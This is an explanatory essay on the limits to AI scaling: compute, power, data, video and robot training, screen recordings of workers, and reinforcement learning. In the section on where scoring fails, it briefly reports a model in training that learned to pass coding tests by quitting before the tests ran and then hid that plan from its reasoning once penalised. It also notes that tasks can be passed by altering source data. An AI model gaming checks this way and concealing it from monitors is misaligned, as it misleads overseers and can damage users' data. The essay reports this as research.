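The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. For leading language models, Epoch AI estimates growth of about five-fold a year since 2020. The known record has grown more slowly recently. GPT-6 Astra used less than twice as much compute as Grok 4, released 14 months earlier. But about half of notable models, including many of the newest, have no compute estimate, so a company may well have trained an undisclosed model with more compute.

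The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs, which has been growing five-fold a year. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly six-fold in 2023. The largest runs can outpace the supply for a while if companies give them a bigger share of the chips or let them run for longer. Companies have some room to do this, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Eventually the largest runs can grow only as fast as the supply. A tenfold increase would then take two and a half years, compared with less than a year and a half at the five-fold rate.

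Companies have already planned the next few increases in computing power. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that the chip maker Nvidia expects 400,000 of its processors to come online for GPT-6 Astra's successor. The computing power of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, which expects Meta's Hyperion site to match 3.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, by January 2028. Running at 40% of a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second each, that many H100s could complete a run of 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. That is 14 times GPT-6 Astra's compute, and by the 20-to-1 rule the run would need about 210 trillion tokens, more than two-thirds of the effective stock.

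### Power, chips and money

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated the largest training run each input would allow by the end of the decade.

| Input | Supply available by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips for training | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
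| Data, including images and video | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Time (some steps must wait for others) | Runs of up to nine months | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, limited first by power and then by chip manufacturing. Training compute would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year from GPT-6 Astra's level to reach that size by the end of 2030.

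Epoch estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need roughly 6 gigawatts of power. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. The larger run would require 5,000 times as much computation, but Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to halve the remaining energy use, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times what Llama required. A later forecast by Epoch and the Electric Power Research Institute, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, is 4 to 16 gigawatts.

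The United States generated 477 gigawatts on average in 2023, so 6 gigawatts is little more than 1% of that. The hard part is delivering that much power to one site, or to a few well-connected sites, in time. The most recent American power stations of more than 3 gigawatts took around five years to build. In mid-2026 the largest known AI data center, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, had a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts.

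Chip manufacturers have to package each processor with high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. In 2024, both packaging and memory limited the supply of chips. Output can still rise quickly. For example, the total computing power of the chips Broadcom shipped for Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

Money now looks like at least as serious a limit as power. The 1.1-gigawatt site cost about $35 billion, so 6 gigawatts at the same price would cost around $190 billion. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's computing bill at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Companies in that position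 need money from lenders and investors to keep building. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, relays the view that AI "is not yet paying its way". Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still projects that growth will continue until 2030, but lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons it might not.

Serving customers takes machines that could otherwise be used for training. Epoch AI estimates that training, experiments and serving users each take about a third of AI's power, and it warned in May 2026 that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A company whose product sells well can afford more chips, but it also has to use more of them to serve its customers.

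### Which input runs short first

Good new public text will probably run short before computing power does. In early 2028, a company could have enough compute at one site to use most of the effective stock of text, counting repeated passes, while the power and chips for a run ten times larger may still be available by 2030. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also expects data to be the limit in the long run, because web text grows roughly linearly and compute exponentially. But it calls compute "effectively unbounded", which is hard to believe when the industry's largest builders are spending all the cash they earn.

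A shortage of text would slow progress less than a shortage of compute. As text runs short, each extra pass over the same data or each added page of lower quality helps a little less than the last, and developers can shift their spending to expert data, synthetic examples and reinforcement learning. Villalobos and colleagues expect such methods to overcome the shortage. These substitutes all need compute, however, so a lack of power or money would slow them too.

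Progress also depends less on record-breaking runs than the scaling trend suggests. The LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) discusses Anthropic's disclosure that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. One user notes that the largest Claude models may be exceptions. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is about a ninth the size of GPT-6 Astra's and needs only 18 trillion tokens, well below even the low estimate of available text.

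## What video, robot and screen recordings add

Cameras, robots and office computers can record far more data than people write, which makes them an obvious source for developers who are short of text. Researchers disagree about whether AI needs any of this data to learn a knowledge worker's skills. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that training on text will never lead to real intelligence. In The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he points out that language models can pass exams, but no machine can do what a house cat can. He has left Meta and raised a reported $1 billion for AMI, a company that builds systems meant to understand the physical world. *Training on massive amounts of text* argues instead that the quantity of text makes up for missing senses. For example, a language model that has never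 seen a sunrise can describe one persuasively because it has read enough about them.

LeCun is describing a real gap, which roboticists call Moravec's paradox. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) gives the example of language models that can solve gold-medal olympiad problems but can't write down the answer with a pencil. Knowledge workers rarely need that kind of physical skill, however. LeCun's examples are self-driving cars and domestic robots, and he expects the early uses of his own systems to be in factories and engines. Even if he is right about all of these, a model trained mostly on text might still prepare tax returns. His argument counts against the forecast about knowledge workers only if skills such as planning and anticipating consequences also depend on having watched the physical world.

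### A child's eyes and a text corpus

LeCun's best-known argument compares the amount of data a young child has seen with the amount of text used to train a large language model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. In the version that *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes, the optic nerve carries about one megabyte a second, so the child has taken in 5.8 × 10¹³ bytes, which LeCun rounds up to 10¹⁴. He gives the same figure for the model's training text, which he says would take a person 400,000 years to read. That estimate is about right. At four bytes and three-quarters of a word per token, 10¹⁴ bytes is about 19 trillion words, which would take about 430,000 years to read at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day.

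The Next Web puts all the text on the internet at 10¹⁴ bytes, which is far too low. The text in Google's index alone is about 30 times as much data as the child has seen, based on an estimate by Villalobos and colleagues.

The numbers in LeCun's calculation have also changed a great deal. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, describes an earlier version with a million nerve fibers per eye, each carrying 10 bytes a second. That makes 20 megabytes a second for both eyes, and LeCun concluded that the child had seen 50 times more data than the biggest language models. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) counts all the senses together and gets only 474 kilobits a second, or about 59,000 bytes.

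| Estimate | Bytes per second | Bytes by age four | Compared with 10¹⁴ bytes of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, earlier version | 20,000,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 12 times as much |
| LeCun, later version | 1,000,000 | 5.8 × 10¹³ | About three-fifths |
| *On the efficiency of human intelligence* | 59,000 | 3.4 × 10¹² | About a thirtieth |

Even an exact figure would be of little use, because a byte of vision and a byte of text carry very different amounts of information. At LeCun's later rate, a child who stares at a wall for an hour takes in more bytes than 6,000 books contain. According to Le's summary, LeCun replies that this kind of learning needs redundancy. He has a point, because a program can learn to predict one part of a recording from another only if the two are related, but redundancy also means that the number of bytes doesn't indicate how much there is to learn.

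A harder problem for the argument is that someone blind from birth has received almost none of the bytes in LeCun's calculation and can still become a lawyer or a programmer. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues from this that abundant sensory data doesn't explain human intelligence. It adds that a fair comparison would count the pictures that leading models train on as well as their text.

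Better evidence for LeCun's view is that people learn language from far fewer words than language models do. Frank (2023) estimates that a child hears at most about a million words a month, which comes to roughly 200 million by the age of 20. GPT-3 trained on 500 billion tokens, or nearly 2,000 times as many words. Sensory experience could be part of the reason people need so few, but blind children learn to talk too, so vision is probably not the main part.

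### Learning from pictures and video

The simplest way to use sensor data is to convert it into a form that a language model can process alongside words. A program cuts a picture into small squares, and a neural network called an encoder turns each square into a list of numbers like those that represent a token of text. Training then continues as before, on documents that mix pictures with writing. To predict the caption "invoice with the total circled in red", the model has to use the squares. This training matters for desk work because it often involves charts, scanned forms and screens. Models still misread many images that people find easy.

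Video is harder to predict than text. A language model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a film. When a camera pans across a room, much of what comes into view is unpredictable. A model that predicts every pixel tends to produce a blurry average of the possibilities. LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract description of the scene and leaves out details such as the position of each blade of grass.

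Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, a Meta project that included LeCun, trained such a model on more than a million hours of internet video. In each step, a program hides parts of a clip. An encoder E converts the visible parts into lists of numbers, and a predictor P uses them to guess the numbers for the hidden parts. A second encoder, Ē, processes the whole clip and supplies the right answers. The error, measured on the hidden parts only, is

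L = ‖P(E(visible parts)) − Ē(whole clip)‖₁

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. If the encoder gave every clip the same numbers, the predictor would always be right, but the encoder would have learned nothing about the clips. To prevent this, the training program sets Ē's parameters to a running average of E's earlier ones instead of adjusting them directly.

More video helped only modestly. Increasing the collection from 2 million to 22 million clips raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by one percentage point. Making the encoder about three times larger added 1.5 points. Accuracy was already around 84%, so there wasn't much room for improvement, but these results give no reason to expect that another tenfold increase in video would greatly improve such a model.

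The robot experiment supports LeCun more strongly. Assran and colleagues kept the video encoder fixed and trained a second network on under 62 hours of robot-arm recordings to predict how a given movement would change the scene. The system receives a photograph of the goal and predicts the results of many possible sequences of movements. It picks the sequence that ends closest to the goal, carries out the first movement, and starts again with a new camera image. They compared it with Octo, a robot model trained on over a million recorded movements, after training Octo further on the same set of robot recordings. Each system had 20 attempts at each task, in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data.

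| Task | Video model plus 62 hours of robot data | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Training on video greatly reduced the amount of robot data the system needed. But the researchers also gave it photographs of the intermediate steps for the pick-and-place tasks, and they tried different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

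Interactive world models do generate the pixels. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) creates a scene from a written description and redraws it as the user moves around, so a person or an AI agent can practice in a simulated place. Such models learn to predict the next frame from the previous frames and the user's latest action. Their pictures can be impressive, but Assran and colleagues note that researchers have tended to judge them by visual quality rather than by how well they help a robot plan. In their tests, Cosmos, a model trained on 20 million hours of video, took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and was worse at handling objects. The equivalent of Genie 3 for office work would be a simulated company where colleagues, software and clients react to mistakes, which more video of kitchens won't provide.

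### Robots that copy demonstrations

Most robot models learn by imitation. A person steers a robot arm by remote control while a computer records the camera images, the instruction ("put the block in the bowl") and the arm's movements. The model learns to produce the movements from the images and instruction. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes the main designs. RT-2 predicts actions as tokens, so it can build on a model that already handles text and pictures. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, adds a separate component that generates smooth motion for delicate work.

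Such robots have improved faster than some experts expected. The person who set 15 household challenges for robots thought they would take years to complete. Within months, a Physical Intelligence robot had completed 11, including washing windows and spreading peanut butter, according to Scientific American.

Imitation often fails in situations that people haven't demonstrated. *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) cites results for π0 and another robot model, OpenVLA, which both succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks. Both scored zero on LIBERO-PRO, a version that moves the objects or changes the task. According to *MotorMind* (2026), the range of a robot model's demonstrations limits its performance, so a new setting or a new robot commonly requires new demonstrations. People have to collect these one at a time, whereas the internet offers billions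 of pages of text.

### Language models at the top of a robot index

In November 2026, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* reported that two general language models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, ranked first and second on its Robot Intelligence Index, ahead of every dedicated robot system. This would be surprising if language models didn't understand the physical world. The index combines results from many robot-control benchmarks into one rating. A 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra has 2,051 points and the robot model π0 has about 1,250, so the odds that GPT-6.2 Astra outscores π0 are about 100 to 1.

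Language models can control robots by writing programs. Chu and colleagues gave Claude Code, a programming agent, access to a simulated robot's computer, with documentation and a few basic tools but no robot training. The agent saves a camera image and a map of distances as files, looks at the image, and writes code to calculate where the object is. It then sends the arm there and takes another picture to check the result. With Claude Opus 5, the agent succeeded in 99% of trials on seven robot-arm tasks, compared with 83% for programs written by human experts. It scored 87% on LIBERO-PRO. On unfamiliar kitchen tasks that combine several skills, it scored only 28%, compared with 5% for RLDX-1, a dedicated robot model.

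These results are strong evidence against LeCun's claim that language models are the wrong foundation for dealing with the physical world. They are weaker evidence that sensor data is unnecessary, because the agents needed a model trained on pictures to find the objects. Playground also believes that the companies have been fine-tuning their newest models for robots. Across 21 language models, robot ratings mostly track coding ability, with a rank correlation of 0.81, but GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points higher than its coding scores predict. Without those points, its odds of beating π0 would be about 11 to 1, below the roughly 20 to 1 that the leading systems had reached before November. Anthropic has been open about its interest in robotics. In July, its paper *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a robotic arm, a simulated humanoid and a real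 four-legged robot. Robot data may therefore have helped put language models in first place, though neither the amount of data nor its effect is public.

The ranking is easier to trust than the size of the lead. *RoboArena* (2025) explains that robots are hard to compare fairly because laboratories struggle to reproduce the same lighting and layout, and even robots of the same type differ. Simulation avoids these problems, and NVIDIA reports that the rankings on its simulated benchmark correlate strongly with RoboArena's real-world ones. But π0 is a weak opponent. It succeeded 6.4%, 1.9% and 0.5% of the time in three sets of trials on NVIDIA's benchmark, so a model can have 100 to 1 odds of beating it and still fail often. Playground found that the top language model fully finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks on one real-robot benchmark, using about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task.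 Playground's claim that the leader's odds now double every five weeks also depends heavily on two models released eight days apart.

Domestic robots are still some way off, as LeCun says, but an accountant needs much less spatial skill than a robot that tidies a kitchen. If general language models can already compete with dedicated systems at controlling robots, a lack of physical experience is unlikely to be the main thing keeping them from doing desk work.

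### Recordings of people at work

The sensor data closest to knowledge work comes from office computers. The internet contains many finished spreadsheets and reports, but few records of how people made them, such as which files they opened or which figures they rechecked. In 2024 Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, said a lack of data was the biggest obstacle to many new abilities, and that nobody had a valuable store of it for agents "just sitting around" (Platformer, *The week that Meta employees became training data*). Meta later paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and put Wang in charge of its superintelligence team.

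In April 2026, Meta began installing software on its American employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots. A memo told staff that the company's models struggled with basic operations such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and that employees could help by doing their daily work (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*). Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them.

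Other companies pay for examples. Roytburg cites reports that OpenAI, through a firm called Handshake AI, was asking contractors to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs after removing confidential material. Doctors, lawyers and bankers also write tasks for AI systems and grade the answers, typically for $20 to $200 an hour, according to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026). Mercor, one of the companies that hire them, says it pays out more than $2 million a day. At $100 an hour, that would buy more than 20,000 hours of expert work a day.

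A developer can train a model on screen recordings by splitting each one into pairs that match what was on the screen with what the person did next. The model learns to predict the action, much as it learned to predict the next token of text. An employer with 600 office workers, each at a computer for 1,800 hours a year, could record more than a million hours annually, about as much as the video V-JEPA 2 was trained on. Much of that would be of little use without a description of what the person was trying to do, which the recording may not contain. The robots' failures on LIBERO-PRO suggest that a model that has only learned where people click may also fail when a software update moves the button. The tasks and grades that experts supply are better suited to reinforcement learning.

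Recordings can plausibly teach an agent to operate software, and agents fail some freelance projects because they lack that skill. It is less clear that recordings can teach judgment. A recording might show a senior lawyer deleting a clause but not her reason, though a model that had seen hundreds of her edits might infer the pattern. Recordings of a research manager would give the model much less to learn from, because a good part of the job happens in conversations that involve no typing.

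Meta's experiment has not shown how much such data helps. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that the company has not explained how it used the recordings or whether it trained any model on them.

Employees objected mainly to the lack of consent. Bosworth told them they could not opt out on a work laptop, though the *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative* says executives could. The petition also warns that the software would inevitably collect social security numbers and health information. Some staff feared they were training their replacements, and in the same week Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. The Next Web (2026) reported that protesters left flyers in meeting rooms and restrooms calling the program an "Employee Data Extraction Factory". More than 1,800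 employees signed the petition. According to Platformer, European privacy law and worker protections kept Meta from introducing the program in Europe.

The privacy warnings proved right within two months, when an engineer discovered in June that people across the company could open the collected data. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* describes a security notice covering 45,000 database tables, whose contents included private conversations and performance data. Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed any of the data, but it suspended the program on June 22. The program was still suspended in September, and Meta says participation will be optional if the program returns.

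## How reinforcement learning turns a text predictor into a worker

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, and the continuation may not do the job at hand. If a client emails to ask why her March payment doesn't match the invoice, the model may continue the text with an accountant's reply or with a second complaint, because many web pages consist of one complaint after another. Even when it writes a reply, the figures will tend to be about as reliable as those in similar replies online.

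Developers deal with the first problem through supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on example requests paired with good responses. The model is still copying, but from better writers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to a good score, even if no person would have done it that way.

### One cycle of training

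Suppose a developer invents a company's books, with 200 payments and an invoice for each, then deletes one invoice and asks a model to find the payment that no longer has one. The task is checkable because the developer knows the answer and a program can compare the model's answer with it.

The model attempts the same task many times. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used 16 attempts at each mathematics problem. The attempts differ because the computer draws each token at random, using the model's probabilities. In each attempt the model first writes out its working, up to 12,288 tokens in most of these experiments, and then gives its answer. A program scores the answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It then calculates

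advantage = score − average score of the 16 attempts

If the model finds the payment in four of the sixteen attempts, the average reward is 0.25. The training program makes every token in the four successful attempts more probable, with a weight of 0.75, and every token in the other twelve less probable, with a weight of 0.25. The model then moves on to other tasks, and it should do slightly better when it gets this one again.

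| Successes in 16 attempts | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +0.94 | −0.06 |
| 4 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 15 | +0.06 | −0.94 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

The model learns nothing from a group of attempts at a task if they all fail or all succeed, so Khatri and colleagues leave those groups out. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, and a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has a 1.6% chance. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on pretraining to produce a model that sometimes succeeds.

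The method is also crude because it gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If the model matches 199 payments correctly and then copies the wrong number, training discourages the good steps along with the bad one. Training reinforces the good steps overall only across many attempts, because they occur more often in the successful ones.

### From answers to actions

Most office tasks require a model to respond more than once. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the software that connects the model to files and applications. In each round, the harness gives the model the task, the latest results and any notes from earlier rounds. The model proposes an action, and the harness carries it out and includes the result in the next round.

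In the invoice example, the agent might open the bank statement, write a formula that matches amounts, and find three unmatched payments instead of one. It would then look more closely and discover that a customer had paid one invoice in two installments. Reinforcement learning works as before, except that an attempt is now the whole series of actions.

An agent that is still learning will delete files and email the wrong people, so developers build practice environments that imitate an email program, an accounting package or an online shop. These are filled with invented records and reset after each attempt. The scoring program can inspect the records directly instead of trusting the agent's claim to have finished. In AndroidWorld, a benchmark built this way that Xu and colleagues give as an example, a messaging task counts as complete only if the intended message is in the phone's database.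 For presentations, the PresentBench benchmark has a second model go through a checklist, which gives a much less certain score.

People have to supply the tasks, invented records and scoring rules for each kind of work. This is a large part of what AI companies pay doctors, lawyers and bankers by the hour to do.

### How far more compute goes

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) measuring how a model's score rises with the compute spent on reinforcement learning. They fitted the curve

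R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of problems the model solves after training with compute C, and R₀ is its share at the start. A is the ceiling on that share, C_mid is the compute that brings half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one set of runs, B was about 2 for the best method. At that value, the model achieves 80% of its possible gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid, so further compute soon adds very little.

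The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for a model with 8 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. The ceiling for their best method was 61% of the problems. Doing the last step of the calculation with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one comparison, and letting the model write longer working also raised it. A larger model outperformed the smaller one while using a sixth as much compute for reinforcement learning.

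A year later, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared this curve with one that has no ceiling, where each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then followed the runs to step 350. The model trained on mathematics stayed on the curve without a ceiling, while the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning, which are closer to what an employer would want to forecast.

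The philosopher Toby Ord thinks this kind of training will soon become too expensive to scale much further. His argument in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) starts from how much a model can learn from each token. In pretraining, each token provides about 3 bits of information once training is well under way. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail score, a whole attempt provides at most one bit. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in pretraining. An attempt at a long agent task can take a million tokens, which lowers the figure further.

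One bit is also the maximum, reached when the model succeeds half the time. By the same formula, a task it already completes 99% of the time yields only 0.08 bits per attempt. This is a problem for office work, where much of the value comes from raising the success rate from 99% to 99.9%.

Ord acknowledges that a bit about whether the work succeeded may be far more valuable than a bit about the wording of a hasty forum comment. His *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* gives evidence that doesn't depend on counting bits, using charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. Letting o1 think 100 times longer raised its score on a school mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Such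 increases were practical while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of total training compute. But xAI indicated in July 2025 that it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining. At that level, a further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the 10,000-fold figure rests on a few points from charts whose axes had no numbers. It also notes that the best method in Khatri and colleagues' study improved more than twice as fast as an older standard one, and that OpenAI had little reason to economize when this training was cheap. As for the cost of long thinking, the price of reaching a given level of ability has been falling very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages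 it would cost $500 two years later.

Epoch's criticism is fair, and there is also a gap between Ord's two arguments. If reinforcement learning were always 30,000 times less efficient than pretraining, its curve on a logarithmic chart would start further to the right but would be no flatter. The curve flattens only if efficiency keeps falling, as it may when attempts get longer during training. Still, his point about training costs is simple arithmetic. AI's rapid progress in 2026 doesn't refute it, because he expected longer thinking to keep producing gains and companies rarely reveal how they divide their compute.

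### New methods or better choices

The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning mostly helps a model choose among moves it could already produce. Cheng and colleagues tested this on language models with 12 to 14 billion parameters by allowing up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. If training only improves the choice, a trained model should solve more problems than the original on the first attempt, but no more when both get 1,024 attempts.

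The trained model usually did worse over 1,024 attempts than it had before training, especially in mathematics, because it had stopped using some methods that occasionally worked. But on a planning puzzle called BoxNet, training raised one model's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on a single attempt and from 34% to 51% over 1,024 attempts.

The researchers also sorted the solutions to 240 questions by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a method that was missing from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 original solutions compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used a faster search. The original model may still have been capable of these methods, because one that it used 5% of the time would be missing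 from 16 attempts 44% of the time. Whether training created a method or only made it more frequent may matter little to an employer, since a worker who reliably uses a good method is worth much more than one who finds it once in a thousand tries.

### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence that this approach can go beyond human-written data. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned to write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Since then, an OpenAI model settled a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in May 2026, and in September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician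 just solved math's most famous problem*.

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved or made progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

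The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had been asked to prove it and had failed, but had found a new related result. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof he had found with Claude. By his own account, he steered the work towards an analogy with a simpler problem, and Claude outpaced him near the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people have ever written.

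Computers checked the proof's 17 million lines, which nobody could have read in a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on November 21. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's final theorem matched that statement exactly, and dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been mathematically proven unable to accept a false one.

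These results go beyond what people knew, but they are less informative about reinforcement learning, because Claude also had its pretraining, a lot of computing time and an expert partner. Few jobs resemble proving theorems, either. A mathematician can state the goal exactly before starting, a failed attempt harms nobody, and a checker can decide whether the work is right without a client, market or court. OpenAI's model made progress worth reporting on about 9% of its problems, which is impressive in mathematics but would be unacceptable for an accountant completing clients' tax returns.

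Even in mathematics, the checker does only part of the job. A computer had established that a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was right, but people still had to work out why. Rubinstein, a mathematician who independently checked the Lean code, is writing a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Two days after the announcement, the draft had reached 265 pages and still assumed thirteen steps of the argument.

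### Where the score fails

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to extend to "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Williams raises the possibility that AI will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right, and the disagreement about knowledge workers is largely about how much of their work can be definitely tested.

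When a task has no automatic test, developers can use a judge instead, either a person or another model with a checklist. But training strengthens whatever the judge rewards. If a judge prefers legal memos with more citations, the model will learn to add citations, including irrelevant ones. Automatic tests can also reward the wrong behavior. A system can pass many of the APEX-SWE software tasks after altering the source data, so a model trained on them could receive full reward for changes that would damage an employer's records.

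OpenAI researchers reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that a model in training had learned to pass programming tasks by making the program quit before all the tests ran. When they penalized the model for writing about such plans in its reasoning, it learned to cheat without mentioning them. Developers can close the loopholes they find, but more capable models are also better at finding new ones.

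Slow feedback is harder to fix with better scoring. Ord quotes the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, who said of month-long projects that "one bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress." A practice environment can run a simulated month in minutes, but this helps only if the simulated clients and colleagues behave like real ones. Nobody knows how to build such a simulation for a research manager's choice of problem, whose results may take years to appear.

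This would matter little if what a model learned on checkable tasks carried over to everything else, but the evidence that it does is mixed. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but didn't help in every other area. Ord suspects that this is typical. Pretraining covers every subject people write about, so it used to produce abilities that developers hadn't planned, whereas reinforcement learning builds great skill in the tasks they choose. In the extreme case of DeepMind's early game-playing systems, training on one Atari game usually interfered with learning another.

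Cheng and colleagues studied small models, and leading companies train on many kinds of task at once, which probably reduces the damage. These companies could also avoid relying on transfer by building practice environments for one occupation after another. A single model trained in all of these environments would still count as general, but progress would depend on how fast people can write good tasks for hundreds of occupations.

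### Learning from the system's own attempts

In the essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on Go, and Rich Sutton argue that AI systems are approaching the limit of what they can learn from human data in mathematics, coding and science, and that agents will learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Their main example is AlphaProof, which started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and then generated a hundred million more.

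Success through reinforcement learning supports only the looser version of the forecast about knowledge workers, in which internet and sensor data provide the foundation. AlphaProof needed a hundred thousand human proofs, and the Riemann proof builds on Mathlib, which people spent years writing. But the model generates the attempts it learns from, so they are neither internet nor sensor data. How far this training can go therefore depends less on how much text remains than on how many tasks can be scored reliably.

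Silver and Sutton warn that if people judge an agent's actions before seeing the results, it can't learn strategies that those people fail to appreciate. They think the scores can come from the world instead. A health assistant, for example, could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep rather than from an expert's opinion of its advice. Sensor data would then provide the scores as well as the training material. Knowledge work has similar signals, such as whether the tax authority accepts a return or a client renews a contract. But most of them arrive months later, and a client may leave because of the price even if the work was good.

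## Measuring progress by the length of task AI can finish

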